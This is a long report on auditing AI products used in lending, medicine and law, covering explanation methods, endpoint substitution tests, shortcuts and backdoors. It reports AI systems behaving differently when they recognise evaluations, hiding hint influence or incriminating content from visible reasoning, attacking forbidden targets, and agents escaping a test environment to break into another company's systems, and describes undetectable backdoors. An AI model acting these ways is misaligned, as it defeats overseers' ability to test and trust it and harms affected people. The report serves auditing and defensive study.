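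In all of these experiments except those by Cyberey and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues, researchers planted the behaviour that auditors had to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviour will also find behaviour that arose naturally. A credit model that learned a bias from twenty years of loan decisions may be harder to audit than one that learned it from a few thousand examples written to teach it.

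The tools for inspecting a model's internals can be unreliable. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that these oracles give vague answers and sometimes make things up. Their improvements made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on models hiding a particular concept developed a blind spot for that concept, although the researchers had expected them to specialize in it. An auditor relying on such an oracle could wrongly conclude that a model had nothing to hide.

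*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the whole field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, concluded that it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. But the experiments mostly measured how often auditors identified a typical behaviour. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for rare, worst-case failures, where gradients can guide the search, and none of the experiments tested that directly.

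### Matching the access to the question

Which access is useful to a bank, hospital or law firm depends on what it wants to know. The judgments in the table cover the most common questions and are based on these experiments and the earlier cases.

| Product | Question | Most useful access |
|---|---|---|
| Loan model | Do approval rates differ between groups? | Many outputs, with each applicant's group known or estimated |
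| Loan model | Does the model combine several inputs into a stand-in for race? | Internals |
| Loan model | Which past borrowers did the vendor leave out? | Training data, and the code that filtered it |
| Diagnostic model | How accurate is it on this hospital's patients? | Outputs, and the patients' confirmed diagnoses |
| Diagnostic model | Does it detect the disease or a sign of treatment? | Outputs on carefully labelled images, with internals to suggest what to label |
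| Legal assistant | Did it fail to find a judgment, or find it and leave it out? | Logs of the search results |
| Legal assistant | Had the model already seen the test questions? | Training data |
| Any of the three | Can a secret trigger change the output? | Internals and permission to retrain, though the methods are unproven |

Suppose the vendor of a loan model dropped every past loan with an incomplete income record from the training data, and this removed 2% of employed borrowers but 30% of the self-employed. The bank's tests might show that the model predicts poorly for self-employed applicants, but neither the tests nor the model's weights would show why. An auditor with the original data could find the cause in an afternoon by counting the borrowers in each group before and after the filter.

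Internals are more useful for the question the Upstart monitor left open, whether harmless-looking inputs combine into a proxy for race inside the model. An auditor could test whether the model's intermediate values predict applicants' race. She would then have to alter those values and see whether the score changes, because a model may contain information that does not affect its score.

For auditing a diagnostic model, the hospital's own patient outcomes are usually the most useful evidence, as the Michigan tests of Epic's sepsis model showed. Internals are more useful for finding possible problems to test. If they show that an X-ray model reacts strongly to one corner of the image, a radiologist can identify what is there and label the images that contain it. The hospital can then measure its effect from the model's outputs alone, as researchers did with chest drains.

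An AI legal assistant has several parts, and an auditor who sees only the final answer cannot tell which one failed. If the answer omits a relevant judgment and a log shows that the search never returned it, the vendor needs to fix the search. If the search did return it, the language model mishandled it. A log of each step would also have shown whether the Stanford researchers' suspicion about Westlaw's missing citations was correct. The vendor normally has these logs and can share them without involving the model developer, so a law firm may find them much easier to get than the model's weights.

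A firm negotiating for access should list the actions it wants to perform rather than rely on labels such as "white-box", because papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count permission to retrain a model as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts it as outside-the-box access. A vendor could therefore promise "white-box access" in good faith and still refuse to let the auditor retrain the model.

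The conditions of an auditor's access can matter as much as its depth. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance and that the researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

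## Whether the evidence an auditor sees matches the system in use

An audit describes the product that a firm's staff and customers use only if the auditor examined that same product. The auditor's evidence may not match it even when nobody intends to deceive. The reasons a product gives may not be the real reasons for its output, the vendor may have changed the model version since the test, and a language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

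### The reasons a refused borrower gets

American lenders have had to explain refusals since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the official interpretation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the interpretation does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and it lets the lender choose its own method of selecting reasons.

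These duties are still in force. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about refusals based on complex algorithms, but this did not change Regulation B itself. The CFPB's new version of the regulation, which took effect on 21 July 2026, removed disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the new version did not change the notice requirements.

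A simple scorecard adds up points, so a lender can read the reasons for a score directly from it. With a more complex model, the lender needs a feature-attribution method, which assigns each input a share of the score. The best-known is SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant after its model predicts a 16% chance of default. The model predicts 4% for a reference applicant whom the bank would approve, and who differs only in having no missed payments and less debt. Adding the missed payments to the reference application raises the prediction to 9%. Adding the extra debt instead raises it to 7%, and adding both raises it to 16%.

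The effect of each factor therefore depends on which one comes first. Missed payments add 5 points if they come first and 9 if they come second, for an average of 7. Debt adds 3 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, for an average of 5. The two averages add up to the full 12-point difference, and missed payments become the first reason on the notice because their average is larger.

This version of the method, which uses a single reference applicant, is called baseline Shapley. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed it for refusal notices. The method needs only the model's outputs, so a bank can calculate its own reasons for a vendor's score and compare them with the vendor's. The number of queries doubles with each added factor, from four for two factors to 1,024 (2^10) for ten.

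### Why two methods give different reasons

In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, two reasonable methods produce entirely different reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of credit limits together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Share under baseline Shapley | Fall in the risk score if only this factor were corrected |
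|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit limits | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications for credit | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, baseline Shapley picks late payments and recent applications. A method that corrects one factor at a time picks the other two. This matters if the credit bureau has misrecorded the applicant's use of her credit limits. Correcting that entry would help her more than correcting either factor on the Shapley notice, but the notice gives her no reason to check it.

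Correcting one factor at a time also fails when a model adds a single penalty if either of two problems is present and the applicant has both. Fixing one problem changes nothing, so the method attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of method depends on what the notice is for, and that the regulation leaves it open.

The reasons given for a refusal can also change with the choice of reference applicant. Suppose a scorecard gives one point for every $1,000 of income and deducts 10 for each missed payment, and the refused applicant earns $40,000 and has missed two payments. Compared with someone who was just approved with an income of $45,000 and no missed payments, she loses 5 points on income and 20 on missed payments. Compared with someone who earns $80,000, she loses 40 points on income, which becomes the main reason. The Wells Fargo researchers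 illustrated their method with a strong applicant like the second. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the approval threshold, which is more useful to an applicant who wants to know where she fell short.

LIME, another popular method, makes many small random changes to an application, records the model's scores and fits a simple formula to them. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) describes this formula as a local stand-in for the model, whereas SHAP weighs combinations of inputs. Because LIME relies on random samples, its explanations can vary from run to run. SHAP's explanations were steadier in the tests in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), though a steady explanation can still be wrong.

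A developer can also make a model's explanations misleading. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) showed that someone who builds a biased model can make these two explanation methods hide the factor behind its decisions. In one demonstration with German credit data, the hidden factor was gender. An auditor should therefore also vary inputs that the explanation leaves out and check whether the decisions change.

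### Reasons written by a language model

A language model's fluent explanation of its answer is easy to mistake for a record of how it reached that answer. Many current models produce a long working text, often called a chain of thought, before a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how often the two differ about what influenced the result.

The study gave 12 open-weight models 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as an opinion from the user or an answer planted in the question's metadata. It examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of these, the hint appeared in the model's working text but not in its visible answer. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some of the wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint, but the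 range suggests that a hospital cannot assume one model's explanations are as complete as another's.

An auditor should ask for a model's working text as well as its answer, though the working text may also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' working text that gave a reason to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein's. The insertions influenced the answers, but the models did not acknowledge this.

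Researchers disagree about what counts as an omission. The judges in *Lie to Me* (2026) accepted a working text as faithful only if it treated the hint as a reason for the answer, rather than mentioning it in passing. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a working text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns against keyword searches, because a model may mention a hint only in a final check that had no effect on the answer. That study used three fairly small models, but the warning applies to any audit that searches reasoning for words like "female" or "Black".

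Models' chains of thought may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there.

### Whether the vendor still runs the model that was tested

Developers often change a model without changing its name. OpenAI published safety information about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published 15 days later, covers an October update to both. A hospital that tested a product built on GPT-6 Sol in September could have been using a different model by mid-October.

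A company that runs a model for customers may compress it by rounding the weights, route some questions to a cheaper model, or set something up incorrectly.

Even one version of a model can have several configurations. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside testing of whether the model could help someone misuse biology. The testers received variants with the same weights but different safeguards. In one test, an early variant with some safeguards switched off rarely refused the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A buyer would have learned very little from a refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" that didn't specify the variant.

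Model cards have similar gaps. On 22 September OpenAI corrected the GPT-6 Astra card's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had run the original tests with the wrong configuration. A clinic that compared products using the card in the first 19 days after release would have relied on the wrong scores. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect how the model is mostly used, and capability at the highest. Neither set of scores may accurately describe a vendor's product that runs the model at a medium setting.

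### Comparing samples from two endpoints

An endpoint is the address where a customer's software sends its questions. A customer who suspects that an endpoint is serving the wrong model can compare its answers with a reference sample from the right one, but two samples from the same model will also differ.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solved this by comparing the differences between samples with the differences within them. Suppose an auditor asks both the reference model and the endpoint to continue 25 short passages, ten times each. She measures similarity by counting the positions at which two continuations of the same passage have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test statistic is then

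(average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

Suppose two reference answers match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match in 12, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match in only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both samples came from the same model, the result would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be chance, the auditor mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new samples and repeats the calculation, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a result of 6 or more, she concludes that the endpoint is serving something different.

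In simulations with ten answers per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compression and watermarking (hidden patterns that identify text as AI-generated). It was much less likely to detect a mild reduction in numerical precision. In a harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a switch to a different model unless both were from Meta's Llama family. For two pairs of Llama models, its power was about 75%.

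Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024, each advertised as serving one of four Llama models. They used Meta's published weights as the reference, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, though with a 5% false alarm rate only one or two should have failed by chance. Some differed more from the reference than an entirely different model would have. This is good evidence that customers were not getting exactly the model they had chosen, but the test doesn't show whether the answers were worse or why they had changed. The providers may have compressed the models or implemented a setting incorrectly.

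*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported that the method's power to detect compression in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than the false alarm rate. The paper also found large differences between instances of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because different companies run it on different software. A failed test is therefore a reason to question the provider, but it doesn't prove substitution.

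The hardest case is an endpoint that serves a different model for only some requests. The test statistic is a squared distance, so if 10% of answers come from the other model, its expected value is 10% squared, or 1%, of what a complete switch would produce. The 6 in the example would become 0.06, which an auditor almost certainly could not distinguish from zero with 250 answers.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test in which the auditor asks the API many ordinary questions, once each, and ranks each answer among those she generates on her own copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test detected partial substitution more often than earlier tests did, but it works only for open-weight models because the auditor needs the weights.

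*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with honest providers whose settings, such as temperature, look suspicious. Temperature controls how much a model varies its wording. The method estimates the temperature from the endpoint's answers, then counts the answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give at that temperature. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers resellers that pass questions on to a developer. It compares their answers with stored "fingerprints" of 16 models, including closed ones such as Claude and GPT, and can estimate what share of the answers came from another model.

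These tests work better for a vendor checking its own supplier than for a hospital or law firm checking a vendor. A finished product adds instructions and search results to each question, so its answers will differ from the bare model's even when the vendor is honest. The hospital or law firm can instead compare the product's current answers with those it gave at validation. This shows whether something has changed since then, but not which model the vendor was running at the time. Only the provider can supply stronger evidence, such as a cryptographic proof of which model ran.

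### Models that show signs of recognising a test

A credit-scoring model that takes forty numbers as input cannot treat a test application differently from a real one unless someone has built it to. Language models can respond differently to tests without being designed to, because their input often contains clues that a situation is artificial. The written reasoning of some models includes statements that the situation is artificial.

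Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days to examine a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the very high setting. Apollo found little misbehaviour in most respects, but concluded that its results were not substantial evidence about the model either way because of these rates and the short testing time.

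This problem was already visible in 2025, when evaluators found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many tests and then generally behaved "unusually well", according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic also decided not to publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (Willison, 2025). Counting a model's explicit remarks about being tested may understate the problem, since Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model's awareness of evaluations was "significant, and not always verbalized".

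Suppose a firm thinks there is a 20% chance that a product has a serious fault, and uses a test like the one in Kaur's example, which catches 90% of faulty products and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. If the product passes, the chance of a fault falls to about 3%. Now suppose a faulty model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does. It passes 55% of the time instead of 10%, and the chance of a fault after a pass is about 13%. Repeating the same test may not help much, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

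A model that recognizes a test might also act more recklessly than it would in real use, because it treats the consequences as unreal. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model often remarked that the exercise might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how far the attacks depended on this.

Realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had Astra write the next step. The model's reasoning showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, a much lower rate than in Apollo's artificial scenarios, although the two figures come from different measurements. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had fewer flagged responses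 when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects later versions to recognise every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. The replayed tasks suggest this forecast is too pessimistic for tests built from real work, at least for now.

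Most of this evidence concerns conduct, such as deception or breaking rules, rather than accuracy. If a summary tool omits an allergy because the vendor's software cut the old notes, the model cannot restore them by recognising that it is being tested. A hospital should therefore discount a clean result most heavily where the model could have passed by behaving better during the test, such as a check of whether an AI agent stays within its permissions.

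### What a firm can check for itself

The easiest check is to read the version identifier in the product's log. It should cover the model, the vendor's instructions, the reasoning setting and, for a legal research tool, the date of the database. But the identifier is only the vendor's statement, and it will not show whether the model has been compressed or has a fault the vendor has not noticed.

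Repeating a fixed set of reference questions, as the bank's validator did with her 500 applications, can reveal both. Suppose a law firm asks its research tool 25 questions with settled answers, ten times each, and 225 of the 250 answers (90%) are correct. Three months later, only 205 (82%) are. The fall is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The firm can save work by first comparing the wording of the old and new answers with a test like Gao and colleagues', and having a lawyer grade them only if the test finds a change.

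The firm also needs to keep checking random samples of its live outputs, because reference questions may look like a test and soon stop resembling its current work. A law firm can do this internally without showing client material to an outsider. If a hospital finds that its summary tool omits important facts when summarising 3% of reference records but 7% of real ones, it should look for harder cases, a faulty data feed or a different configuration before suspecting that the model responds differently to test questions.

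A bank can check refusal notices in the same way. Every quarter it could take 200 refused applications, change the factors named in each notice to the values of a barely approved applicant, and resubmit the applications to the model. If the score hardly moves, the notice probably named the wrong factors. The bank should change the named factors together as well as separately, because when either of two problems can trigger the same penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place.

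The firm should also decide in advance which events will require it to repeat its validation, because staff who depend on a product will find reasons to put it off.

| Event | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| The vendor announces a new model, or new instructions to the old one | Run the reference questions and a sample of recent cases before staff use the new version |
| Reference answers change without an announcement | Ask the vendor for the cause, and limit use of the product until it explains |
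| Live errors exceed reference errors by more than an agreed margin | Check the data feed and the configuration, then repeat the full validation |
| The developer corrects a published score | Find out whether the firm relied on that score, and replace it with a local test |
| Stated reasons often fail when staff vary the named factors | Stop giving those reasons to customers or clinicians until the vendor fixes the method |

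A small clinic may not have the staff for all of this. It should start with live samples, because they include its own patients and data feed, and add a few reference records to tell roughly when a change happened.

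## Defects that survive a clean standard audit

A firm can do all of these checks, get a clean result and still be using a defective product. Sometimes nobody tested the case that would have revealed the defect, especially if the fault is rare or affects only small subgroups or groups that the data doesn't record. Sometimes the auditor tested the right cases but judged the results by the wrong measure. Some defects would not appear in the outputs however many tests an auditor could run. Two further problems lie outside the product. Many firms may share the same errors, and professionals may trust an output they should have rejected.

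### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

American health systems use commercial algorithms to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Algorithms of this type have affected millions of patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one such product. They had risk scores, costs and medical records for patients at one academic medical centre, so they could compare the scores with the patients' health as well as their costs.

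At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted health care costs, which were lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

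A model can pass an accuracy check on cost and still direct less help to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, as some invented figures show. Suppose each chronic illness costs $2,500 a year to treat in white patients and $2,000 in Black patients, who see doctors less often, and a model predicts these costs perfectly. An auditor who compares predicted with actual costs finds no error, even within each group. But if the hospital offers extra help to patients with predicted costs of $10,000 or more, white patients qualify with four illnesses, while Black patients need five.

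The auditor can find this fault without the model's weights if she knows what the model predicts, which the vendor can easily tell her, and has a measure of illness that does not depend on spending. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results are better measures than a count of diagnoses, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded illnesses. But some of these people will have no laboratory results.

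*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls the fault "label bias" and tells reviewers to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also describes a related fault in a stroke risk model, in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may perform differently for people who use little care.

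Obermeyer and colleagues warned that their findings came from one algorithm at one centre and might not apply elsewhere, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. They also suggested that convenient, seemingly effective proxies can cause bias in many other settings, which seems right, because companies tend to train models on whatever is easy to record. For example, a vendor might train a legal research tool to predict which judgments lawyers click on. The tool would then favour familiar cases but still get a perfect score on a test of how well it predicted clicks.

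### Image models that recognise the hospital

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that correlates with the right answer in the available data but has little to do with the task. The collapsed-lung model that did much better on patients with chest drains is one example. X-rays can also carry traces of the hospital that took them, such as the metal letter a technician places beside the patient to mark left or right. If one hospital has sicker patients than another, a model can score well just by telling the hospitals apart.

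Suppose a test set contains 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. Pneumonia is present in 400 patients at the first and 50 at the second. A model that looks only at the hospital marker on each X-ray gives every image from the first hospital the same high score and every image from the second the same low one. Its AUROC on the combined set is 0.75, so it might pass for a mediocre but useful tool. Within either hospital, its AUROC is 0.50, which is no better than chance.

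*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) reports a case of this problem. The researchers trained a model on X-rays from two American institutions with very different rates of pneumonia. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from a third. Another model correctly identified which of the two institutions an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. When the researchers equalized the rate of pneumonia in the data from both institutions, they no longer found a significant drop at the third.

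An auditor can look for this kind of shortcut with black-box access. She can calculate results separately for each hospital, cover the marker and resubmit the image, or use X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data. The last option requires the vendor to say where its data came from. Newer methods, such as the clustering that led Bissoto and colleagues to the pacemaker images, can help find possible shortcuts nobody had thought of, but someone still has to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common.

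### Planted behaviour that tests cannot find

A dishonest vendor could also plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company keeps a backdoor and sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to change minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank approves the loan. The bank's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the details that trigger it.

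Suppose that one input in 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, activates a backdoor. An auditor who had run a million random tests every second since the universe began would have had less than one chance in 700 trillion of finding such an input.

The proofs cover every efficient search method as well as random tests. A method counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Goldwasser and colleagues proved three main results, each assuming that a particular mathematical problem has no efficient solution.

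| Models covered | What the auditor can examine | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Models trained with random Fourier features | Weights and training data as well | "Continuous learning with errors", a problem related to lattices, is hard |
| Neural networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Weights and training data as well | Sparse principal component analysis, a problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard |

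In the first case, an auditor who can query both the original model and the backdoored one cannot find any input on which they differ. Even if she obtains some altered applications that work, she cannot make new ones. The other two results hold even against an auditor with far more access than any bank in this account has had, but they cover simple models. One covers models built with random Fourier features, a method that turns each input into random wave-like quantities and fits a simple formula to them. The other covers models built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Neither result covers large language models or the many-layered networks used to read medical images, though *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has since extended this research to deep networks.

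The same paper identifies a weakness in the 2022 result for random Fourier features. Someone without the key can efficiently fool that model at least as well as the key holder can. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no advantage over other attackers, and a bank would address the more immediate danger by protecting the model against ordinary manipulation of inputs.

These theorems concern what a vendor could do and are no evidence that any vendor has done it. A bank is probably much more likely to buy a model with an accidental bias than one with a cryptographic backdoor. But an auditor should not certify that a product contains no hidden behaviour. The exercises in which auditors uncovered hidden objectives do not justify such a certification, because the researchers who planted those objectives had not protected them cryptographically. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*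 (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone who can tamper only with the training labels cannot obtain that protection. An auditor may still fail to notice the poisoned data.

A firm can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed adding random noise to each input, which works only if the firm knows roughly how large the secret alteration can be. A bank might, for example, round every requested amount to the nearest $100 before scoring it, which would erase a signal in the last two digits but not one hidden in the applicant's address. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a firm can weaken or remove some backdoors using only black-box access. Their methods work only when the model is supposed to learn certain kinds of pattern.

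### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still stand

AI systems made considerable progress in attacking cryptography in 2026, which could in principle have undermined these proofs. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, but affected no production system. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms but said the findings did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

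The black-box proof would still hold if any one signature scheme were broken, because it needs only some secure scheme to exist. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* states this requirement as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on such functions, so if they turned out not to exist, the cryptography that protects a bank's other systems could also fail.

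Continuous learning with errors depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Structured lattices have extra regularity that makes encryption faster but may also help an attacker. On 30 November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had found a quantum attack on some structured lattice problems that becomes far faster than earlier attacks as the problems grow. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

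CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems. They run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential. The 2022 backdoor result depends on general lattices, so its assumption appears to hold, although CIRG did not assess continuous learning with errors.

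The result for ReLU networks ultimately depends on a puzzle called planted clique. Suppose that any two people in a population of a million know each other with probability one half, except in a secret group where everybody knows everybody else. Efficient methods can find the group if its size is around the square root of the population, here about 1,000. Despite decades of work, nobody knows an efficient method for groups that grow more slowly than the square root, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026).

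That paper appeared in September, shortly before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation does not settle the puzzle, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still too slow to count as efficient. But much of the evidence for planted clique consists of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, and a new kind of algorithm might succeed. All three assumptions still appear to hold in early December 2026, though the one behind the ReLU result is perhaps the least secure. If one of them proved false, the proof that relies on it would no longer hold, but auditors would not necessarily have a practical way to find backdoors.

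### Errors that many firms share

An audit examines one firm's use of a product and cannot show whether other firms are making the same mistakes. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable applicants. If their errors are independent, one reliable applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If all five use the same credit score in the same way, that rises to one in ten. Each lender's audit would show the same 10% rate in both cases.

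Buying from different companies does not necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
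|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. If a law firm bought two research tools built on such a pair, both tools would make nearly the same mistakes.

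However, random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Suppose two independent models each answer 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly. If half the questions are easy, each model is right 70% of the time, and that average alone implies that both will be right or both wrong on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). The actual figure is 66%, because both models do worse on the same questions. Separating the effect of question difficulty from similarity between the models helps explain their agreement, but it matters much less to a client whose lawyer got the same wrong answer from two tools.

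More recent work also finds strong correlations. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which could have affected the figures. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among n forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

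n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten runs provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent runs. Two runs provide as much as about 1.2, so a doctor who asks the same model for a second opinion gets very little extra information.

None of these studies tested the finished products that vendors sell to banks, hospitals or law firms, and many of the models are old. Still, shared errors could weaken one of the few outside checks on legal AI, which is review by opposing lawyers. They have uncovered many invented citations, and they will catch these with any tool, as long as they look up each case. But if both sides search for precedents with similar models, both may miss the same judgment.

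Shared errors can also inflate a vendor's own test results. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A buyer should therefore ask who graded the answers in a validation summary. If a language model did, a professional should regrade a sample.

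In hiring, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked people at random, 0.3% (0.75^20) of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. A lending regulator could run a similar test by sending the same invented applications to several banks' products, which an auditor of one bank cannot do.

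### Professionals who accept a wrong answer

A standard audit usually measures how often the product is wrong, but the harm to patients and clients also depends on how often the professional notices the errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer.

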